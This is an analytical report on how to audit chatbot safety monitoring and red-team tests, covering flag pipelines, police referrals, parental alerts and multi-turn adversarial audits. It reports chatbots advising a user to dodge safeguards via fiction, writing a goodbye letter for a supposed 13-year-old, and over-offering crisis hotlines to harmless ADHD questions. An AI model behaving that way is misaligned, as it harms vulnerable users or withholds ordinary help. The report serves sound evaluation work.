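Messages in a conversation aren't independent evidence of harm. A novelist may write ten dark remarks for the same character, and the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first. Software that counted each remark as separate evidence would wrongly flag many novelists. Scoring whole conversations can catch more cases where harm develops gradually, but it requires a harder judgment about what the messages have in common.

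OpenAI writes that "a single message may seem harmless on its own" while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse, and says it has improved how ChatGPT recognizes such patterns. It doesn't explain how much of a user's history its monitoring software reads. This matters because conversation scoring can fail in several ways. Software that averages the scores lets 300 messages about homework dilute ten alarming ones. Software that reads only the latest 50 messages misses earlier warnings, and software that treats each chat separately misses a user who starts a new one every night.

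Operators take these shortcuts to save money. Software that rereads the whole conversation after every new message processes 1 message, then 2, then 3, which adds up to 45,150 readings for a 300-message conversation, compared with 300 if it reads each message once. An operator can save money by running a cheap classifier first and sending only suspicious chats to a more capable model, but harmful chats that the classifier misses never reach the second model.

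According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has admitted that its chatbot's safeguards are also less reliable in long conversations. The chatbot is therefore more likely to give a bad answer in the conversations that a message-level classifier handles worst.

### Queues, reviewers and appeals

At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or refer it for a more detailed review. The company publishes no time limit for these reviews. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

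A small shortage of reviewers can cause long waits. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the staff close 950, the backlog after 30 days is 1,500 cases, and a new case waits more than a day and a half unless someone prioritizes it. The median waiting time can hide this because operators usually calculate it from closed cases, and the cases that have waited longest may still be open. The auditor should ask for the age of the oldest open case in each category of harm.

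Reviewers can also undo a correct decision by the software. A complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's automated system closed a user's account in August 2025 over activity related to mass-casualty weapons. According to the complaint, a reviewer decided the closure was a mistake and reopened the account the next day, although the chats named people the user was stalking. An auditor who sampled only the flags that reviewers had confirmed would miss such cases, so an audit also needs a separate sample of overridden flags.

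OpenAI's documents differ on appeals. In April 2026 the company wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". On its moderation page, updated six days later, it says only that it "may reassess" a decision and that it "may" tell users about an enforcement action. An auditor would have to agree with the company on which text it should be held to.

Appeals can correct unfair bans, but not a reviewer's decision to wrongly dismiss a threat, because the person in danger doesn't know the case existed and so nobody appeals. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore some evidence that the operator bans few people unfairly, but it doesn't show whether the operator catches dangerous users.

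### When an operator calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that a small team reviewed the chats of users who were planning to harm others, and that it might refer a case to the police if there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. By April 2026, it had described a deeper investigation for the most serious cases, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will make a referral. In the April text, OpenAI still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

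The looser test of "credible" risk probably fits real threats better, since few people type out a complete plan, but it is harder to audit. A second person can check whether a chat names a target. Deciding whether a vague conversation shows a credible risk requires judgment, so the auditor needs the reviewer's written reasons and the completed criteria for each case.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police from July to September 2026, according to a company post described by Rijo (2026). The post doesn't break the figure down by country or give the number of arrests, earlier totals or the number of conversations behind it. It also doesn't say how many cases reviewers considered but decided not to refer, so the figure could mean that OpenAI is cautious or that it is overwhelmed.

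OpenAI is more exact about its other contacts with the authorities. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. The government requests are a separate channel, in which the authorities approach OpenAI. OpenAI's policy for these requests is to hand over data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

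OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo, it hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. An auditor looking for error rates could start with OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law calls for indicators of how accurate companies' automated moderation is, though a single figure for all content would reveal little about accuracy on threats or self-harm. A 2025 California law, summarized in a state Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. The office will post data from the reports online.

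The content of a referral also needs checking. Rijo writes that one case OpenAI cites involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police had to judge his intent from only half of the conversation. An auditor should compare the file OpenAI sent with the full chat.

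Anthropic's referrals raise the question of whether an operator sets a lower bar for reporting threats against its own employees than for threats against strangers. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), based on records, counts at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to the company's staff and offices. Five concerned threats in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. OpenAI's published test would rule out a referral in such doubtful cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because these threats were against the company itself, and most employers would call the police early. But an auditor could reasonably ask any operator whether it applies the same bar to both kinds of threat. An auditor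 could also check an operator's figures from outside, since referrals leave a record at the police department.

### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. They say that 181 of these scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

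If these figures are right, the software detected enough to justify human review, and the failure came after detection. Even if a service sent its reviewers only messages that scored above 90%, they would have received 23 of these.

The weekly count of flags would have been the best warning. According to the Raines, Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. Flags increased roughly as fast, so the flagged share of his messages may have hardly changed. An operator that tracked only the share could have missed the escalation.

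The Raines also allege that detection failed. They say the photograph of a noose that Adam uploaded shortly before his death scored 0% for self-harm. By their count, he had already discussed hanging 42 times. Those discussions made the picture's meaning obvious, but a classifier that scored only the picture could not use them.

The Raines present the scores as records from OpenAI's own systems, but they attribute the 0% to the Moderation API, a tool that outside programmers can also use. If someone ran the chats through that tool after Adam's death, the scores show what the tool can detect, which may differ from what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. An auditor could determine where the scores came from by checking the company's logs. Citing OpenAI's documentation, the Raines also say the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Because harmful messages are rare, the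 tool could reach that accuracy and still miss many of them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued in its court reply that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also argued he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and by getting around its safety measures. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, but it doesn't address the flag counts.

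Both sides' numbers could be correct if recommending help was the only response OpenAI had built for a user at risk of suicide. ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times while 377 flags led to no further action. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in the fall of 2025, after Adam's death. An auditor would check what the software was supposed to do after each flag, because improving the classifier would not have helped if flags triggered no action.

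### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It killed eight people, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI described its handling of the case in O'Leary's letter of February 26. According to the letter, its automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account for a violation but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

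Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is the law firm that represents the Raines, so it has an interest in how people see OpenAI. If the report is accurate, though, the case file should record the disagreement, and an auditor would want to read both sides, because the final decision alone would not show that the case was contested.

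Unlike the Raines' account of Adam's case, this one includes human review and a ban. The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but did little about the danger. It may even have reduced what the company knew, since the user could continue on an account that nobody had linked to the first. The file should therefore show auditors both the ban and whether the same person came back.

O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today, because its criteria are now more flexible. She wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so the company may have adopted them before the shooting. If it did, rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria could have brought this one back to a reviewer in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. When an operator loosens its criteria, an auditor should ask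 whether it rechecked recent cases that had narrowly missed the old ones.

It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find the person, judge the threat to be real and have legal grounds to act. To judge the decision without hindsight, an auditor would mix the file with others from the same month and give them to experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If they pick out this case, the original decision was probably poor. If 50 other files look just as alarming, the fault lies more with the test than with the people who applied it. A looser test would also have sent the police to 50 other homes, which is where the privacy objections to referrals start.

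O'Leary has since promised that OpenAI would give the Canadian police a direct contact and get better at detecting users who return after a ban. In December 2026, OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses for conversations that suggest a risk of violence, which give it options short of a ban.

The case has also raised doubts about ChatGPT's replies. *Mother Jones* reported in September 2026 that the chatbot had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine doesn't describe its sources. B.C.'s attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*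 (2026).

The legal duty to report a dangerous user is in dispute. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a court accepts that argument, an auditor may have no stricter standard for judging police referrals than the operator's own policy, which the operator can change.

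### Tracing flagged cases to their outcome

Whatever the criterion, the auditor tests the pipeline by following individual cases through it. The auditor draws these cases from the complete log of flags, because an operator would naturally choose ones that were handled well. Before drawing the sample, the auditor compares the number of flags in the classifier's log with the number of cases in the review queue. If the log shows 1,000 flags for a week and the queue shows 960 cases, someone has to explain the missing 40. They may be duplicates, or a software fault may have dropped them before review.

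A random sample would consist mostly of cases that reviewers rightly dismissed, so the auditor should sample separately from dismissed cases, bans, alerts, overrides and cases that nobody opened. OpenAI makes so few police referrals that an auditor could read every referral file from a given quarter. The most revealing cases are probably those that reached the deeper investigation but were not referred to the police. This group would include a case like the Tumbler Ridge account.

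The auditor rebuilds the timeline of each case from the logs. A hypothetical case involving a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's might look like this.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:04 | A message scores 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| 22:05 | The case enters the urgent queue |
| 01:40 | A reviewer opens it |
| 01:43 | The reviewer passes it to a senior colleague |
| 09:15 | The senior colleague confirms a serious risk |
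| 09:50 | The parent receives an alert |

The alert took 11 hours and 46 minutes. The longest delay came between the two reviewers, perhaps because no senior colleague works at night, yet the operator could truthfully advertise that a person opened the case in under four hours. The first reviewer spent only three minutes on the case, which is plausible for a short chat, but if the conversation ran to 200 messages, the reviewer can't have read it all.

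The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law, described in the Assembly committee's analysis, would have given operators 12 hours to notify the parent of a child at substantial risk. This alert would have met that deadline by 14 minutes. The final wording requires notice "as soon as practicable", and an auditor could well decide that a large company can practicably employ a senior reviewer at night.

To check consistency, the auditor removes the outcomes from a set of files and asks other trained reviewers to decide the cases again. The raw agreement rate can mislead. If two reviewers each dismissed 90% of cases at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, so 85% agreement would be hardly better than chance. The auditor should also check whether disagreements cluster in one language, on one shift or among users of one age group.

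The sample size also limits what the auditor can conclude. If 60 randomly chosen alerts include no late ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all alerts are late. At a service that sends 10,000 alerts a year, nearly 500 could still be late.

In some cases, the auditor should work backward from a known event, such as a lawsuit or a police report, and search the operator's logs for what the software and the reviewers did beforehand. This can uncover conversations the software never flagged, although auditors can't tell from a handful of known tragedies how often that happens.

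Both methods work best on recent cases. Anthropic, for example, can keep safety scores for years after it deletes the flagged chats. An auditor examining a disputed case from three years ago might therefore find a score of 0.94 and a reviewer's decision to dismiss it, but no conversation to check them against.

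## Testing the safeguards from outside

Testers outside the company have the whole conversation, but they never see a score or a reviewer's decision. They can observe only the chatbot's replies and, if they also control the parent's account, any alerts that arrive. Several groups tested popular chatbots this way in 2026. Their results conflict in places, partly because they set up their tests differently.

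### Designing a test

Testers start by copying the company's promise word for word and recording the date. OpenAI tells parents that they can receive notifications "in certain high-risk situations", which commits it to very little. Testers therefore have to add their own standard, such as an alert within an hour of an explicit statement about suicide, and they should write it down before they start. Otherwise, the company and the testers may end up arguing about what was promised instead of the results. Fried (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that when testers found that teenagers could easily leave ChatGPT's study mode during hours set by a parent, OpenAI answered that it had designed the feature that way.

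The choice of account matters as much as the wording. A chatbot may respond differently to free and paying users, or to a 13-year-old with a linked account and a 17-year-old without one, so testers record the plan, the registered age, the country and every setting. They also need to know when each feature went live. OpenAI announced alerts to parents about eating disorders on August 18, 2026, but did not switch them on until September 10, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A missing alert on September 1 would therefore not be evidence that the feature fails.

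Testers then write a persona, with an age, a history and a way of typing, and decide how closely to follow a script. If they fix every message in advance, each product receives the same words, but the third message may not make sense after the chatbot's second reply. If they improvise, the conversation is more natural, but nobody can repeat it exactly. The Institute compromised by fixing each persona's backstory, its opening disclosures and how those disclosures deepened.

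Longer conversations also reveal failures that single prompts can't. One of the Institute's testers told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget the conversation. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. The tester couldn't check whether OpenAI's monitoring software still had them.

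Someone must decide what counts as harm before seeing any replies. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts in advance and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The other 189 show whether the chatbot overreacts, which matters because a teenager who sees a hotline number under every question may stop noticing it. None of the 30 prompts about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them.

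Testers also need to run each prompt many times. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a prompt one time in ten. A single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five runs will still miss it 59% of the time. Testers need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Graders should first answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply names a hotline, and then judge whether the reply is harmful. A second grader should mark at least a sample of the replies without seeing the first grader's marks. The Institute had at least three experts review the quality of the replies to each mental-health prompt, but it didn't calculate how often its graders agreed, so readers can't tell how much its judgments depend on who made them.

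To test parental alerts, the tester records the time of each disclosure to the minute, then checks the parent's email, text messages and phone notifications for several days. The script should contain no threats against real people, because OpenAI refers some users to the police and the test could trigger a referral.

### What sets off an alert to a parent

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Between July and September 2026, the institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18 and half afterward. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings, not a separate model. OpenAI applies them to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

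To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who cut herself and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent's account received an alert. ChatGPT told one supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were on for her account.

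Four alerts did arrive elsewhere in the Institute's testing, on two accounts that testers had used for hundreds of mental-health prompts. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and another after three days. After the launch, the other two came within an hour of testing on the topic, which met OpenAI's target. Neither of these gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how severe a single disclosure is.

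OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written by a member of the team, reports that testers also saw failures well beyond that window. The number of accounts in each group limits what the results can show about the alert rate. If a dozen comparable accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If only six of them had been linked long enough, the limit would rise to 39%. Either rate would be too low for a parent to rely on, but a test with no alerts would not prove that alerts never arrive.

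The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH) ran a test that avoided the problem of linking time. The group, which combines research with campaigning, changed its name from the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2026. It published the results in November as *Safety Not Found*, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes.

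Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the method in more detail. In October, researchers set up a 13-year-old's account and a parent's account for each of four countries, the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked the two accounts in each pair and left the teen's unused for at least a day. Then they asked the chatbot the same 30 questions from each teen account, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse, starting a new conversation for every question.

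The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after testing ended. The Irish parent later received another alert warning that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teen's account.

The quick alerts in Britain and Ireland count against the Institute's explanation, because those accounts were less than two weeks old and had no long history of sensitive conversations. One of the Institute's own alerts, an email about suicide and self-harm, also fits the explanation poorly. It came from a test on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it didn't have weeks of history either. Something else may separate the accounts that produced alerts from the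 ones that didn't. It could be the wording, a change to the software between September and October, or one reviewer's judgment, but testers outside OpenAI can't tell which.

CCDH found two missed alerts on properly linked accounts, and even one would prove that the safeguard can fail. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often it fails, because two alerts out of four are compatible with a true alert rate of anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

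CCDH says that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is fair if each question counts as a case, since 120 questions produced only three alerts. But a parent needs only one alert to step in, and half the parents got at least one, as OpenAI promised. The result is worse for eating disorders, where 40 questions across the four accounts produced no alert. The Institute had received an alert on that subject a month earlier, but on a paid account, and all of CCDH's accounts were free. It would be easy to test whether the plan makes a difference.

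The Institute also tested AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, and similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This suggests that a faster response is technically possible, but a fair comparison would also need each product's rate of false alarms, because an app that called parents even when a teenager was joking would do very well on this test.

### Crisis referrals before and after a launch

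The Institute sent the same mental-health prompts through accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch, so it could compare ChatGPT's replies. The shares below are for prompts that the psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis resource.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
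| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, substance-use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance, but the drop in hotline referrals for depression is too large to be explained that way. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was worse at recognizing when a teenager needed someone other than a chatbot. The Institute requires a referral in 95% of the cases that warrant one, and ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of them. Largely for this reason, the Institute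 rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

The before-and-after design can't show that the teen mode caused the changes because, as the Institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September. Testers could have used adult accounts as a control group by sending them the same prompts in both periods. If hotline referrals had fallen only on the teen accounts, the teen settings would have been the likely cause.

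OpenAI says that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because the Institute measured the share of replies to a fixed set of prompts that included a hotline, while the number of hotlines shown to teenagers also rises if more of them use ChatGPT or ask it about suicide. OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations warranted a hotline, and how many of those included one, to settle the matter.

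The Institute also tested whether ChatGPT can recognize a child who has registered as an adult. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle school and puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's software never moved the accounts into the teen mode. OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version, but it ended too early to show that the age prediction fails.

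The testers did not expect either the linking delay or the prediction delay. Without the operator's help, the safest course is to run a test for much longer than the safeguard should need and to report each day's result separately.

Outside testers can sometimes work out how a feature behaves without seeing its code. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the Institute's testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminders apparently depend on the length of a single chat, not the total time spent on the app.

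The Institute has its own conflict of interest. It acknowledges on the summary page of its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that some of its money comes from companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. It also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. The check was sensible because it revealed the three-hour delay, but it would have been more useful before the tests.

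### When 41% of answers are harmful

CCDH's researchers judged 49 (41%) of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. They then returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 more minutes on each. This produced another 49 harmful answers, bringing the total to 98 (82%). When OpenAI paused the Irish account, the researchers counted their unfinished attempts there as safe, so the 82% may slightly understate how often persistent prompting would produce a harmful answer.

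The precision of the 41% figure depends on how similar the results were across the four accounts. If the 120 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 50%. But the researchers asked the same 30 questions on each account. If ChatGPT treated each question identically every time, the test would have only 30 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 25% to 58%. The correct width is probably between these two. An auditor can estimate it by checking how often the four answers to the same question received the same grade.

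A larger difficulty is that the Institute tested the same product only weeks earlier and reached a milder verdict. It found that ChatGPT for Teens didn't generally provide self-harm methods, whereas CCDH reports that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old. The two groups asked different questions and perhaps defined harm differently. An answer that discourages self-harm and gives a hotline number but also mentions a dangerous detail might pass one group's test and fail the other's. CCDH counted some answers with crisis resources as harmful, which is reasonable if the rest of the answer could lead to injury. The best way to resolve the difference would be for each group to grade the other's transcripts.

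Neither group's figures show how often real teenagers receive harmful answers, because that also depends on how often teenagers ask such questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 40% of a set of scripted questions harmfully and does equally badly on similar questions from real teenagers. If 1 in 1,000 messages from teenagers resembles the scripted questions, 0.04% of the chatbot's answers to teenagers are harmful. If 1 in 100 does, the share is 0.4%. Real teenagers may also phrase their questions in ways that are easier or harder for the chatbot to handle. Estimating the real rate requires a sample of real conversations, which only the operator can provide.

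The failures would still matter even if they were rare among real users. At a service that answers 10 million messages from teenagers a day, 0.04% is 4,000 harmful answers. Scripted questions also work well for comparing products, or versions of the same product, as long as testers keep some of the questions secret. If they publish all of them, an operator can train its next model on the test.

OpenAI says it is reviewing CCDH's findings and argues that testers don't apply the method consistently to other AI products. That objection would matter for a ranking of chatbots, but it doesn't address the transcripts themselves. CCDH has an interest in the outcome, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. This is another reason for outsiders to check its grading.

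CCDH has also tested what happens after a user complains. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's web form for EU users. OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The researchers had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI use the account's chats to improve its models, a precaution that other testers could copy.

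### The website and the developer interface

CCDH's earlier study, *Fake friend* (2025), reported that 53% of 1,200 answers were harmful, but those answers came from the API, the interface that programmers use. The 41% reported in 2026 came from the ordinary chat product, with different questions, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT became 12 percentage points safer.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested both interfaces where they could. They took their definition of harm from Canada's Bill C-34, an online-safety bill the government introduced in June 2026. They covered six of the bill's seven categories of harm, in English and French, and left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. In each of 420 tests, a simulated hostile user pressed a chatbot over several turns for content it should refuse. The chatbot produced the harmful content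 in full in 145 of them (35%).

| Product | Developer interface | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

The figure for Claude's website is calculated from the other results. The 420 tests across seven systems work out to 60 each, and subtracting the failures implied by the other six rates from the total of 145 leaves about 4 for Claude's website. With 60 tests, a rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Gemini's two results are therefore too close to tell apart, but the difference between Gemini and Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

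ChatGPT's website failed much less often than its API, but the two ran different models. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the website mostly ran the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The gap could come from the website's extra safeguards, the different models or both.

Meta AI's low rate is easier to explain, because its website uses a classifier that blocks dangerous requests before the model can answer. Steel and colleagues call this blunt but effective. Their audit can't show how the classifier affects harmless users, because a chatbot that refused every request would score 0%, the best possible result. They argue that companies already lose customers when their products are overcautious, but have almost no incentive to make them safer, since the victim of a harmful answer is rarely a customer they would lose. That is a fair reason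 for a legislature to worry more about harmful answers. An auditor judging a safeguard still needs to know both how often it misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, just as a service's monitoring needs both recall and precision.

The language of the test can also change the result. The API version of Gemini 3.5 Flash produced the harmful content in 77% of English tests but only 47% of French ones. An auditor who tested only in French would have underestimated how often it produces such content in English.

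To compare the website and the API fairly, Wang and colleagues submitted each prompt to both within seconds of each other, so that a model update couldn't affect only one. They used a new browser session for every trial and ran each question five times. Besides the accuracy gap of 3.4 percentage points, the API answers were more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 2.1 percentage points more often through the API than on the website.

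Several differences between the website and the API could cause such gaps. The website adds hidden instructions, and it may filter inputs and outputs, change how long the model reasons, and send different users to different versions of a model. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and, where possible, web search and other tools to keep the comparison clean. A teenager's account normally has memory on, so it differs from the API even more than the website did in their experiment.

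A chatbot's website can be slightly worse than its API at school mathematics and still be better at refusing to write a suicide note. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the websites were on average less accurate than the APIs, but in the Canadian audit ChatGPT's website was more likely than its API to refuse dangerous requests. API tests cannot check alerts to parents, because those alerts depend on linked consumer accounts.

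### Simulated users and automated graders

All of these tests take a lot of work, but researchers can run more of them by having language models play the users and grade the answers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes SIM-VAIL, a system that does both. The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as reassurance, agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. The system ran three conversations between each profile and each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

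Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a clinically relevant failure. Each conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Other runs of Claude then graded the chatbot on 13 kinds of mental-health risk, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers checked the AI grader in several ways. A second grader from OpenAI ranked the conversations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers also collected 488 ratings of individual exchanges from 27 clinicians. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the AI's was only 0.49, but the correlation between two clinicians who rated the same exchange was even lower, at 0.41. The AI was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, which is a modest standard when clinicians disagree this much. Averaged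 over hundreds of conversations, such grades can still show real differences between chatbots, but a single grade of 7 is weak evidence that a particular answer was dangerous.

The clinicians found the conversations fairly realistic and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. This suggests that the style of the messages is realistic, but it doesn't show that real patients ask for the same things in the same proportions.

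Chatbots behaved worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, which a test with single prompts would have missed. The problem was often ordinary agreement and warmth, which help most people but can strengthen a delusion or make an isolated person more dependent on the chatbot. The chatbots scored significantly better in the same kinds of conversation with simulated users who were mentally healthy. Intervening early in an escalation also reduced the risk.

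Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior, 1.02 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Since Claude models had played the users and done the grading, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received from Claude. The researchers concluded that favoritism didn't explain Claude's lead. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they compared scores from two different graders. To rule out favoritism, they would have to have GPT-5 test and grade the other eight chatbots as well.

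The researchers tested the models through an API, and newer ones have since replaced most of them, so the ranking is of little use to a parent choosing a chatbot in December 2026. The method will stay useful longer. The software that runs the conversations is open source, so an auditor could adapt it to send the same 30 simulated users to a chatbot's website, where the operator's own filters and age settings apply. The auditor could then repeat the test whenever the model changes.

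## Estimating what the monitoring misses

To estimate how many dangerous conversations an operator's software misses, someone has to read a sample of the real conversations it didn't flag, because tests with scripted or simulated users can't show that number. Dangerous conversations are so rare among the unflagged ones that even a large sample may contain only a handful.

### What flagged conversations can't show

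A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a month, of which 0.15% are harmful by the audit's definition. Its classifier has 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,000 | 49,925 | 61,925 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 9,935,075 | 9,938,075 |
| Total | 15,000 | 9,985,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 61,925 flagged conversations, 12,000 are harmful, so precision is about 19%. An auditor can estimate this from a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, which would contain about 194 harmful ones, giving a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 22%. At two minutes per conversation, one person could read the sample in a week.

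That week of reading gives no information about recall. Suppose the service had 60,000 harmful conversations and the classifier still caught 12,000 of them. Recall would be 20%, but the flagged conversations and the precision could be the same as before, because the difference would lie only in the conversations the classifier didn't flag.

### Reading a random sample

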